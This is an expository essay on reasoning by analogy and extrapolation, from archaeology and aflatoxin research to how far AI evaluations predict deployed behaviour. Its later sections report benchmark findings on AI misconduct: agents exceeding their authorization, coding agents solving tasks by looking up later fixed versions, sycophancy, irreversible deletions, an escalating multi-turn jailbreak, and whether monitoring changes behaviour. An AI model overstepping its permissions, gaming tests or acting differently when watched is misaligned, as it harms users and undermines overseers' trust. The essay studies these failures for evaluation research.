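Binford ran none of these tests in the paper. His many ethnographic examples only showed that people elsewhere had smoked hides in this way, although Ravn writes that they had "tested out and proven" Binford's interpretation.

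Two years later another archaeologist, Munson, found a rival explanation of the kind Binford's last test called for. Recorded peoples had also used smoky pits to blacken the insides of pots. Ravn thinks this fits the Illinois pits better, given the corncobs and the dates and location of the finds. Binford's test by style could not have settled the matter, because a prediction helps to choose between two explanations only if they predict different results. If women made the pottery, as he assumed, and also smoked it over the pits, the two styles should vary together in that case too.

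### Can tests do without analogy?

Wylie agrees that archaeologists should test their analogies, but denies that testing frees them from relying on analogy. One reason is that a test in any science covers a limited number of cases, so anyone who accepts a general hypothesis because it passed is still reasoning beyond the evidence.

The other reason is more specific to archaeology. Archaeologists can't observe the past activity that a hypothesis describes, so they have to test the hypothesis against remains, which they must first interpret. A needle is evidence of sewing only because archaeologists know how other people have used needles. Similarly, Ravn's canoe supports his paddle hypothesis only because he knows how people move canoes. Wylie therefore treats a successful test as an extension of the original analogy, because it adds another similarity, which is valuable if nobody would have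 expected it otherwise.

Binford later largely came to share this view. In 1983 he wrote that he and his colleagues could not have used the archaeological record to test "the accuracy of meanings assigned to archaeological facts". By then he wanted archaeologists to find out, in the present, how different activities produce different remains.

Wylie's reply refutes the claim that tests are independent of analogy, but most of Binford's practical advice still holds, because the analogies used in a test are often much safer than the one being tested. Hardly anyone doubts what a needle is for, so archaeologists can reasonably rely on that while they argue about what a pit was for.

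### Source-side and target-side work

Wylie concludes that archaeologists have to investigate both ends of an analogy. They have to study why and under what conditions a behaviour occurs where somebody can observe it (source-side work), and look for signs that the same causes operated in the past (target-side work). An archaeologist who does only source-side work may understand potters' ribs perfectly and still apply that knowledge to people who had no pots. Without source-side work, an archaeologist may not know what a finding means. For example, an absence of needles beside the pits would count against Binford's interpretation if every recorded people who smoked hides also dropped needles there, but it would not be evidence either way if sewing usually took place indoors.

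The two kinds of work can also correct each other. William Longacre ran tests in the Southwest that resembled Hill's. The tests raised doubts about what he and Hill had assumed, so he went on to study how the Kalinga of the Philippines make, use and discard pottery.

Once archaeologists know what causes what, a source no longer has to resemble the target as a whole. Wylie takes an example from Gould, who thought that some early humans may have lacked fire. Without fire to protect the camp, carrying meat home would have dangerously attracted other predators. Living carnivores might then be a better guide than living hunter-gatherers to what early hunters did with a carcass, though hunter-gatherers would still be the better guide to behaviour that depends on human intelligence and social life. The combined picture would match no living group, which is a good answer to critics, including Gould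 himself, who complained that analogy can only reconstruct a past that resembles the present.

### Later arguments for and against

The dispute continued after Wylie. Holly Hayter wrote in 1992 that analogy provides "only models, hypotheses and ideas", which is close to Binford's position of 1967. The philosopher Currie, in *Ethnographic Analogy, the Comparative Method, and Archaeological Special Pleading*, replies that biologists use the same reasoning to study extinct species and treat the results as evidence. Biologists call this the comparative method, and they use it to explain a likeness between species either by common descent or by separate adaptation to similar pressures. These two explanations correspond roughly to the archaeologists' analogies with and without historical continuity.

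Currie's main example is *Homo floresiensis*, the extinct human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, which stood about a metre tall and had a very small brain. One hypothesis is that it inherited these features from a small early ancestor. Another is that its ancestors were larger and shrank on the island, as elephants did there. The usual model of island dwarfism counted against the second hypothesis because it predicted a brain about twice as large. Weston and Lister therefore compared extinct dwarf hippopotamuses with full-sized ones and found that the dwarfs' brains had shrunk more than the model predicted.

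A hippopotamus is a useful source here if it shares the processes that control growth with the human relative, even though the two are not much alike in other ways. According to Currie, the hippopotamuses make dwarfing a possible explanation, but biologists would need more cases, preferably among primates, to call it likely.

Currie concludes that we cannot accept or reject ethnographic analogy as a whole. Its value depends on how similar the cases are in relevant respects, how stable the behaviour is and how many independent examples there are. This is persuasive against Hayter, because if this kind of argument is evidence in biology, it can hardly be mere inspiration in archaeology. But it does not show that human customs are regular enough in any particular case. Where they are irregular, Currie would use the analogy as one line of evidence among several.

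The disagreement arises partly because people use analogies for different purposes. In *Three Uses of Analogy*, Nyrup (2020) distinguishes using an analogy as evidence for an interpretation, as a source of new interpretations, and as a reason to investigate an interpretation further. Each use has its own standards. Munson's pottery-smoking interpretation would have been worth raising even if it had been no more likely than hide smoking, because it showed that Binford's interpretation had a real competitor.

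In *Mortar and Pestle or Cooking Vessel?*, Nyrup (2021) goes further and defends analogies that fail. The mortarium was a Roman bowl with a heavy rim and a gritty inner surface, which Roman writers describe as a vessel for mixing and pounding. It spread in Britain after the conquest, even to farms, and some archaeologists took this as a sign that Britons had adopted Roman cooking. The Roman texts are a reasonable guide to how soldiers from the Mediterranean used the bowls, since they probably brought their cooking habits with them. But applying the same texts to British farmers assumes that the farmers had adopted Roman cooking, which is what the bowls were supposed to show.

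In 1943 the archaeologist Oswald proposed a different source for the analogy, the similar-looking bowls in which people in northern France and Savoy curdled milk. Many mortaria had soot on the outside, which fitted his proposal because heating helps to separate curds from whey. Cramp and colleagues later analysed residues in mortaria from six sites in Britain and one in Germany, and found traces of plants more often than in ordinary cooking pots. Even at Stanwick, a farming village where several pieces contained milk fat, plant residues were more common, so the bowls there were not used only for cheese. Nobody has established what mortaria were used for.

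Nyrup considers this progress. He models the worth of pursuing an analogy as an expected value, multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding the results. There are six outcomes, because the hypothesis may be true or false and archaeologists may accept it, reject it or suspend judgement. Earlier defenders of analogy had mostly argued that archaeologists were more likely to reach the truth than the pessimists supposed. Nyrup argues instead that rejection and justified doubt are valuable in themselves, because people want to know how past societies differed from one another and from their own. That is a good reason to keep making comparisons, but it does not make their conclusions any better supported.

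Other recent criticism concerns the living societies used as sources for analogies. According to Ravn, Matthew Spriggs warned in 2008 that researchers on Neolithic Europe had borrowed too freely from the Pacific, especially its "Big Men", leaders who win a following by their own efforts. Spriggs thought such leadership might be partly a product of contact with Europeans, which had reduced some Pacific populations by as much as 90 percent. He preferred comparisons that use archaeology to trace a region's long-term history. Paul Roscoe replied that losses in New Guinea were far smaller, certainly below 30 percent, partly because the colonisers had stopped wars between tribes. He added that no society, past or present, has lived in isolation.

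On Wylie's account, a society changed by contact can still serve as a source, unless contact changed the conditions that produce this kind of leader. If it did, the Big Men are a poor guide to Neolithic Europe, even where the farming looks similar. Population figures are relevant to whether those conditions changed, but are not enough to establish it alone.

Sterelny (2022), in *Ethnography, Archaeology, and the Late Pleistocene*, proposes using evidence from living peoples less directly. Researchers would build a general theory of how foragers behave under different conditions, test it against ethnographic evidence, and then apply it to prehistoric sites, including sites unlike anything known today. They would not need to find a living people who closely resemble the prehistoric one, which may not exist. But their conclusions would depend on whether the theory holds outside the conditions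 in which it has been tested.

### What remains of the similar-environment condition

Binford largely accepted Ascher's canon, but he doubted that a short rule could cover every circumstance in which one part of a culture depends on another. He thought archaeologists should judge each argument by how closely the inferred feature would vary with the features they cite. Together with Wylie's account of relevance, this makes the similar-environment condition more exact by requiring the source and the target to be similar in whatever causes the behaviour in question.

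This is sometimes easier to satisfy than Ascher's wording suggests, because the climate, the landscape and most of the technology can differ as long as they don't affect the behaviour. It can also be harder. If people on Gould's Australian reserves shared the work of toolmaking because they had a market for the tools, a similar landscape could not make up for the lack of a market in the desert.

Whether two environments are comparable depends on the behaviour being studied. Evidence from the Arctic is a better guide to whether people at Star Carr prepared skins than to who prepared them. A test of an AI model may likewise reproduce the conditions that determine one kind of behaviour in deployment but not those that determine another.

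To apply the revised condition, archaeologists need to know what causes a behaviour, and often they don't. Without that knowledge, they cannot tell which differences are harmless, so matching the whole environment as closely as possible is still sensible. The unknown causes may be among the things they have matched.

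## How can we know the target is similar before we have observed it?

An archaeologist or an evaluator who knows what causes a behaviour in the source still has to show that the same causes operate in the target, which nobody can observe. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem mainly with examples from medicine and economics. Researchers in those fields use "extrapolation" for the step from one setting to another and "external validity" for the extent to which a result holds outside its original setting.

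### The extrapolator's circle

Extrapolation is only worthwhile when we can't learn what we want by studying the target directly. But to show that the source is a good guide, we seem to need detailed knowledge of how the target works, and with that knowledge we wouldn't need the source. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews and quotes at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Critics of animal experiments have used this argument against extrapolating from rats to people.

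Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates the circularity with a simple example. Suppose an experiment in population A shows that X causes Y through an intermediate step Z. To learn whether X also causes Y in population B, we might check whether X leads to Z there, and whether Z leads to Y. If both hold, we know that X causes Y in B, and the experiment in A has contributed nothing. In a milder version of the problem, the experiment contributes almost nothing, because even a very different result in A would hardly have changed our prediction for B.

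One way to avoid the circle is to assume similarity until somebody finds a reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott objects that we know of the fewest differences between things we have barely studied, so the rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least.

Evaluators can easily end up in the circle too. The most convincing evidence that a test resembles deployment would be a record of how the system behaves in deployment, but anyone who had that record would not need the test.

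### Comparative process tracing

Steel argues that partial knowledge of the target can be enough if it covers the right part. In comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces the effect in the source. They then compare source and target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. The most useful stage to compare is a bottleneck, a late stage that every route from cause to effect must pass through. Any earlier difference that matters will show up there, so researchers do not need to examine the earlier stages in the target.

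Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in groundnuts and other foods. It drew attention in 1960, when contaminated groundnut meal killed turkeys. By 1967, researchers had shown that it causes liver cancer in rats (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025, *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*). Yet ordinary laboratory mice developed no tumours even on food containing 150,000 parts per billion. Liver cancer was also more common among people exposed to aflatoxin, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Feeding people the poison to find out would have been unethical, so researchers needed to know whether humans were more like rats or like mice in this respect.

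Aflatoxin is fairly harmless until the liver converts it into an epoxide, a reactive compound that binds to DNA and causes mutations. The liver can also neutralise the epoxide by attaching it to glutathione. Whether an animal gets cancer depends largely on how much epoxide reaches the DNA before the liver neutralises it.

Comparing only the conversion stage would have wrongly suggested that mice are in the most danger. According to Eaton and colleagues, mouse liver makes the epoxide about twice as fast as rat liver and five times as fast as human liver. But in one set of measurements mouse liver also neutralised the epoxide about fifty times as fast as rat liver did, and mice had only 1.2 percent as much aflatoxin bound to their liver DNA as rats had. When researchers depleted the mice's glutathione, the binding rose thirtyfold, which is good source-side evidence that neutralisation protects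 the mice.

Researchers got the human evidence from liver cells in the laboratory. Human liver can barely neutralise the epoxide with glutathione. Researchers also found the mutation typical of aflatoxin both in living rats and in human cells in a dish, and Steel concluded that the rat was the better model.

Later work supports his advice to look at a late stage. Human liver neutralises the epoxide with glutathione even less well than rat liver does, so comparing that stage alone would make people look far more vulnerable than rats. Eaton and colleagues report that the DNA damage in human liver cells is closer to that in rats than this would predict, perhaps because another enzyme also helps neutralise the epoxide, and they judge that the rat has been a useful stand-in. In *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, Gerdemann and colleagues (2023)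 found that, unlike in older measurements, rat cells attached the epoxide to glutathione about as well as mouse cells did, yet they still had much more DNA damage. They called the overall pattern of breakdown products in the three species "hardly comparable", so a requirement that every stage match would have ruled out the rat.

The method supports a fairly modest conclusion. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that researchers can use Steel's theorem to infer that aflatoxin promotes cancer in humans if the mechanism is intact in at least some of them. The theorem assumes that the different routes from aflatoxin to cancer in rats do not work against one another, and it does not give the size of the risk. Trott notes that human cells in the dish had more damage of this kind than the cells of living rats, so the effect in rats might be a minimum for humans, but he adds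 that the dish itself could explain the difference. Khosrowi reports that Reiss (2010), in a review of *Across the Boundaries*, questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers had escaped the circle at all.

It is debatable how much of comparative process tracing is new. Guala, in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers it the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but not different in spirit from older accounts of analogy. It does look much like Wylie's combination of source-side and target-side work, though it usefully adds advice on where in the target to look.

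An evaluator can sometimes find a bottleneck in an AI system's surroundings. Suppose the system could delete a company's customer records only by sending one particular command to a database. The evaluator can check whether the deployed scaffold will allow that command without knowing what users will ask. If the scaffold blocks it, the system can't delete the records. Otherwise, the failure is possible, but the evaluator doesn't know how often to expect it.

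### Three levels of difference

To predict how often something will happen, researchers have to account for differences that process tracing doesn't measure. Khosrowi sorts these differences into three levels, which he illustrates mostly with schools. Suppose an experiment in one district shows that smaller classes improve students' performance, and that the gain is larger where the teachers are better.

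A second district may differ in how often the relevant conditions occur. If it has fewer good teachers, its students will gain less from smaller classes. The districts may also differ in how strongly a condition acts, so that the same improvement in teaching adds a lot to the gain from smaller classes in one district and hardly anything in the other. And they may differ in which causal routes exist. Extra lessons might help students in the first district review what they learned in class. In the second, classmates might look down on anyone who needs extra lessons, so the students who take them lose confidence and do worse in tests.

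Khosrowi says the three levels are a practical convenience and that some cases could go under more than one heading. A missing route, for instance, is much the same as a route whose strength is zero. A simple equation shows why the distinction is useful all the same:

> effect of the treatment = *b* + *g* × *W*

Here *b* is the effect the treatment has on its own, *W* is the amount of some condition, such as the quality of the teachers, and *g* is how strongly that condition changes the effect. Researchers can often measure *W* in the target before anyone tries the treatment there and put that value into the equation, but the answer will be right only if *b* and *g* are the same in both places. The surest way to measure *g* in the target is an experiment there that varies both the treatment and the condition. But that experiment would also reveal the treatment's effect in the target, so the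 researchers would no longer need to extrapolate it.

They might look for some visible sign that *g* differs, and adjust for that. Khosrowi doubts this will often work. People's psychology may affect how they respond to a policy without showing in anything else they do, and a sign that goes with a strong response in one place may not go with it in another.

### The transport formula

Economists and statisticians usually adjust for how often conditions occur by reweighting, which means changing each group's weight in the average. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain when this is legitimate. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and that the literature is full of "threats" to external validity but has little about the assumptions that would justify applying a result elsewhere.

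In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is:

> P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*)

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is an age group. P is a probability in Los Angeles, and P\* is a probability in New York. The expression do(*x*) means that researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it, and Σ means a sum over all the age groups. We multiply the probability of the outcome in each age group in the Los Angeles trial by that group's share of New York's population, then add the products. Demographers have made adjustments like this for about a century.

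The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in justifying the assumption behind it. Once we know people's age and treatment, also knowing their city must not help us predict the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables with this property "S-admissible". To use the formula above, researchers must also have measured those variables, and the treatment must not affect them.

To make the assumption visible, the researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They add an extra arrow pointing to every variable whose workings might differ between the two cities. If they leave that arrow off the outcome, they are claiming that people of the same age respond alike in both places. Adding one to every variable means they have no reason to think the cities share any mechanism, so they can't use the trial to learn about New York. They have to use what they already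 know to decide where the extra arrows belong, which Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge is demanding.

Data alone often can't show whether the target is similar. Suppose researchers want to apply a result from Los Angeles to New York, and they recorded people's language skills but not their age. Skill doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome, but it varies with age. New Yorkers have a different spread of skills. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers' skills differ because their ages differ, the unadjusted result may be wrong. The records of treatment, outcome and skill fit both explanations.

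### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI system handles two kinds of work, short chats and long tasks in which it uses tools such as a file editor. In tests it fails in 1 percent of the short chats and 10 percent of the long tasks. The test set contains 90 percent short chats and 10 percent long tasks, but deployment will have equal numbers of each.

| | Share of long tasks | Failures in short chats | Failures in long tasks | Overall failure rate |
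|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Prediction after reweighting | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Deployment, if long tasks are harder there | 50% | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |

The overall rate in the test is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. With the deployment shares, the transport formula gives 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. This correction is worth making because it nearly triples the estimate and takes only simple arithmetic. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) develops a more elaborate correction for cases where the system's outputs, or the people who rate them, differ between the laboratory and deployment.

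But if long tasks in deployment fail 20 percent of the time, the true rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. Reweighting can't reveal this, because it changes only the share of each task type and keeps the failure rates from the test. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 5.5 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

Sometimes finer categories would help. Suppose that, in both the test and deployment, the system fails 5 percent of long tasks in which it only reads files and 25 percent of those in which it changes them. If a quarter of the long tasks in the test involve changing files, but three quarters do in deployment, the average failure rate rises from 10 percent to 20 percent. "Long task" was a poor label, just as language skill was a poor substitute for age. An evaluator who had recorded whether the system changed files could have predicted the higher rate.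 But the evaluator has to suspect that this matters before dividing up the tests, and dividing them will not help if the same task is harder in deployment.

The system can also change the shares. Pearl and Bareinboim show that when the treatment affects a variable, such as cholesterol in a trial of a heart drug, the weights must be the shares that would occur under the treatment. If a struggling system turns short jobs into long ones, records from before its release will show too few long tasks.

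Deployment may also include situations that no test category covers. Suppose the deployed system has permission to send payments and the tested one did not. The deployed system could then pay the wrong person, which was impossible in the test. The formula requires a failure rate from the test for every category of deployment, and the test provides none for payments. An evaluator who leaves payments out implicitly assumes either that they will never come up or that the system will fail at them about as often as it does in the other categories.

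*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public sets of harmful test requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots in ordinary use. The test requests scored about 0.18 for similarity to one another and less than 0.06 for similarity to the ordinary queries. The paper acknowledges that the test sets may be much closer to what attackers send. It argues that an evaluator who finds no harm in such a test learns nothing about deployment without a further assumption that links the test to deployment.

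### Attributing an effect and predicting one

Khosrowi argues that process tracing, which checks which causal routes exist, will often do little to help forecasters. He distinguishes attributive extrapolation, in which the suspected cause and effect have both already occurred in the target and researchers want to know whether one produced the other, from predictive extrapolation, in which neither has occurred yet.

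The aflatoxin case was attributive. Both the exposure and the liver cancers had already occurred in people, so researchers could look for evidence of a connection in the target itself. *Fifty Years of Aflatoxin Research in Qidong, China* describes particularly good evidence, a mutation in the tumour-suppressing gene TP53 that is strongly associated with aflatoxin. Researchers found it in 52 of 97 liver cancers from Qidong, where people's exposure was high, and in none of 22 from Beijing. All the tumours in an earlier sample from Shanghai and Qidong also contained hepatitis B virus, so the mutation is evidence that aflatoxin contributed, but not that it acted alone.

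For prediction, Khosrowi gives the example of bed nets. A study in population A finds that free insecticide-treated nets reduce malaria. The effect depends on people hanging the nets over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. A government wants to know whether free nets would work in population B, where nobody has ever had one. It can't use survey data to check whether households hang up their nets, or whether those that do have less malaria, because no household in B has a net. If it hands out nets to find out, it is running the experiment in B and no longer needs the result from A.

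This argument applies only to statistics gathered by observing the target, which economists generally prefer. Khosrowi suggests other evidence that researchers could gather without handing out any nets. They could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a free net. People may misjudge their own future behaviour, or tell the researchers what they want to hear in order to get a net. But someone who intends to fish with the net may well say so, and that would be enough to cast doubt on the causal route. Khosrowi accepts that this is close to what Steel recommends, and concludes that process tracing can avoid the circle in many cases but perhaps not in all.

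Partial checks also have to fit together. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that evaluators can have good evidence for each step from a benchmark to a claim about real use and still lack good evidence for the whole claim. In one legal research case, a benchmark and a deployment study are both sound but do not connect. Likewise, if the researchers tested the insecticide in one region and interviewed people in another, they would not know whether nets would reduce malaria in either region.

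Archaeologists are usually in the attributive position. The prehistoric behaviour they study has already happened, and some of it left remains. Starna, for instance, could check Curren's idea about gorgets against the sites where they were found. Archaeologists can at least look for such evidence, although remains can mislead and some behaviour leaves none.

An evaluator who predicts a system's behaviour before release has no such remains to examine, because the system hasn't yet done anything in deployment. Nobody can carry out the equivalent of Starna's check until the system is in use, and by then its failures may already have harmed someone. Process tracing is well suited to investigations after an accident. Investigators who want to know why a deployed system deleted some files can compare the logs of what it did, stage by stage, with what happens when they try to reproduce the failure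 in a test.

Before release, the evaluator can still do the equivalent of testing the mosquitoes by inspecting the scaffold, listing the permissions it will grant, and asking the customer what the system is for. Records of how people used an earlier system may also help. Khosrowi finds that evidence from similar past interventions brings in a new assumption, that the old and new interventions work through the same mechanisms. An evaluator who relies on an earlier system's record has to make that assumption about two different models, and can test it only by measuring the forecast's errors after release.

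Even good information about the target may go out of date once the intervention begins. Trott retells one of Steel's examples, which comes from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project allowed farmers in a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone was better off, including poor villagers who worked for wages. But farmers now had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire people, so wages suffered. The wealthier farmers had also given feasts and harvest bonuses to secure workers when they needed them, and the new arrangement undermined those customs too. A careful study of the village before the project would have described relations between rich and poor accurately but been a poor guide to what followed.

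Releasing an AI system can change its users' habits in the same way. People who find it reliable in short chats may start giving it long tasks, and later let it act without asking them. The deployment shares in the transport formula are therefore forecasts too. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that writing down a probability distribution does not establish that future interactions will follow it. In the invented example, an evaluator who surveyed users before release might have found that only 10 percent of their requests were long tasks and concluded that the test mix was exactly right.

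## What counts as a comparable environment for an AI system?

Before comparing a test with a deployment, an evaluator has to decide what belongs to an AI system's environment. Ascher's canon requires similar surroundings and similar ways of using them, and both requirements apply to AI systems with a little interpretation. The surroundings include the system's tasks and inputs, its users, its instructions, its tools and the outside state those tools read and change, its memory, the length of the interaction, its permissions, and any monitoring.

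The scaffold affects both requirements. It supplies part of the model's surroundings, such as its tools, and shapes how the model approaches a task, much as technology does for a human society. Just as hunters and farmers used the same Plains differently, one model can use the same files and tools differently under different scaffolds.

### Tasks, users and instructions

The form of a task can change the result even when its content stays the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. Scores on most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Models avoided sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) 19.6 points more often when they wrote their own answers. A program scored the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the written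 ones, so the difference in scoring may also have contributed to the gap. Either way, real users rarely give a model a list of answers to choose from, so a multiple-choice score is weak evidence about how it will answer them.

The wording of a test can also affect how a model behaves. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios in which they had to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. When the same questions appeared in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 points for the steadiest model and 52.5 points for the least steady.

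Users are harder to reproduce than questions, and many tests of customer-service agents have a second model play the customer. One is τ-bench, a widely used set of airline and online-shop tasks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran all 165 of its tasks with 451 people as the customers. They called the simulation an "easy mode". The same agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and seldom got angry. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of those from GPT-4o, one of the models playing customers.

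Different groups of users are also different environments. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people in four countries work through 18 of the shop tasks with one agent. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the older Black group had only 22 people.

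Their results also show that similar averages are poor evidence that two environments match. The researchers had chosen tasks spread evenly from those the agent always failed with a simulated customer to those it always completed, so its average with simulated customers was 50 percent. With Americans it was 45.2 percent. But the agent completed 30.8 percent of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39 percent of those it had completed in three of five simulated runs. Some of this is chance, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the averages would have missed that the simulation made some tasks look too hard and others too easy.

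Instructions had the largest effect of any feature Pochampally varied. In one pair of scenarios, the agent could move a meeting, but the user had asked for the move in only one of them and had asked just for a review of the calendar in the other. Across such pairs, models chose to act 78.3 to 100 percentage points less often when nobody had requested the action. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, three models made the right choice at least 97 percent of the time. A test with a clear policy is therefore a poor guide to a deployment where the company leaves the decision to the model.

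### Tools, outside state and permissions

A capable model can look weak if its tools are missing or broken. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults that researchers found by reading records of what agents did during tests. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10 percent.

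The outside state can also make a test too easy. Some coding agents solved a problem by looking up later versions of the project, which the evaluators had left accessible. A deployed agent can't look up the answer because nobody has yet fixed the bugs it is supposed to fix.

Whether anyone can undo an action matters too. Moving a file to the trash and deleting it for good may both fit an instruction to clean up a folder, but models chose the irreversible action 16.7 to 63.3 points less often in Pochampally's test. The exact figures are uncertain because about half of the pairs that varied reversibility or stakes also changed something else. A test on disposable files may overstate how readily a model would delete somebody's only copy.

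If a test scaffold withholds a permission, such as sending payments, the test can't reveal whether an agent would misuse it. But granting the permission isn't enough to make the test comparable, because a scaffold often allows actions that the user hasn't authorized. For instance, an agent asked to read one message may have access to the whole mailbox. To study overreach, the test has to reproduce this gap between the agent's access and what the user has authorized.

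AuthorizationBench, another test from 2026, targets that gap with 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Pochampally reports that four models exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material they read, so a test that includes only attacks could miss much of the problem.

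### Length, memory and monitoring

Long interactions give users more chances to overcome a model's refusals. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites an attack that gradually escalates a conversation while referring back to the model's own replies. It succeeded 56 percent of the time against GPT-4, more often than other attacks of the period. The paper also cites evidence that models become less reliable over long interactions, partly because earlier mistakes in the record make further mistakes more likely.

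Longer runs can also help a system. Kirgis and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving as evaluators let them process more text. Each tenfold increase improved performance by roughly the same amount. A test that stops early will underestimate what the same agent could do for an attacker who lets it process more.

Memory extends an interaction beyond a single conversation. An agent that keeps notes may store a customer's false claim on Monday and act on it on Friday. An evaluator who starts every task with an empty memory will never see this.

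Monitoring can change the outcome without changing the model's behaviour, as when an employee stops a mistaken payment. It might also change the behaviour, if the model responds to signs that someone is watching. The nearest measurement comes from Pochampally's pairs in which other people either would or would not see the result of an action. Visibility made little difference, with effects ranging from a fall of 16.7 points to a rise of 1.7. But the recipients of an email are not supervisors, so these results don't show that supervision has no effect.

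### Using the same surroundings differently

Changing a model's scaffold can change what the model is able to do, even on the same tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. A scaffold that let the model explore several lines of reasoning raised its success rate from about 7 percent to as much as 74 percent. An evaluator who had tested only the bare model would have badly underestimated how well it could do with the scaffold.

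Scaffolds often matter less than this, and Gringras provides the best evidence. The main experiment tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then in three scaffolds. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another used several agents. Each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, split a prompt into parts for separate copies of the model and combined their answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

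The map-reduce scaffold had an effect partly because it changed the task. When it split up multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so most copies of the model answered an open question and another copy had to turn their replies into a choice. An evaluator could easily have missed this because the original question still included the options.

Scaffold choice explained 0.5 percent of the variation in Gringras's results, and benchmark choice explained 15.1 percent. But large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. All four benchmarks score answers to questions, so the small average effects are weak evidence of what models do when they can delete files or spend money.

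*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compared agents on scientific tasks and found that a model's family influenced which kinds of tools it used more than the scaffold did. In these cases, a test of the same model in another scaffold would be a fair guide to its choice of tools, but not necessarily to whether it used them safely.

### Model, scaffold and context

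Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that any claim about a deployed system's alignment, roughly its fit with what people want from it, should name the model, the scaffold and the context. They write this as:

> *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

Here *B* is the deployed behaviour, *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffold (including its instructions, memory and tools), and *C* is the context (the users, kind of work and oversight arrangements). Their example is a medical assistant asked about a drug interaction. The model answers immediately in one deployment, but in another the scaffold makes the same model first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. Nobody could tell these deployments apart by studying the model alone.

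Two trained coders scored 16 current benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction. None measured whether a model's answer helps the user check it, for example with cited evidence or a statement of uncertainty. Only τ-bench earned even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the model reaches an answer. The benchmarks that did examine interaction covered different parts of it, and only one of the 16 fully tested whether a model adapts to a particular user over a long conversation.

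The researchers then ran a small experiment with three models, using 15 medical, legal and technical questions and four sets of instructions. This produced 180 transcripts, which two coders rated without knowing which instructions the model had received. One set told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer. On questions that left out important details, the average ratings for helping the user check, on a scale from 0 to 2, were:

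| Model | No special instructions | Instructions to support checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The same scaffold raised Claude's score to the top of the scale and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Llama scored higher without it, although the differences between its scores under the four sets of instructions were not statistically significant. The experiment was small, with 12 such questions for each model and set of instructions, and the "scaffolds" were only instructions. It is still good evidence that an evaluator can't measure a scaffold's effect on one model and assume the same effect on another.

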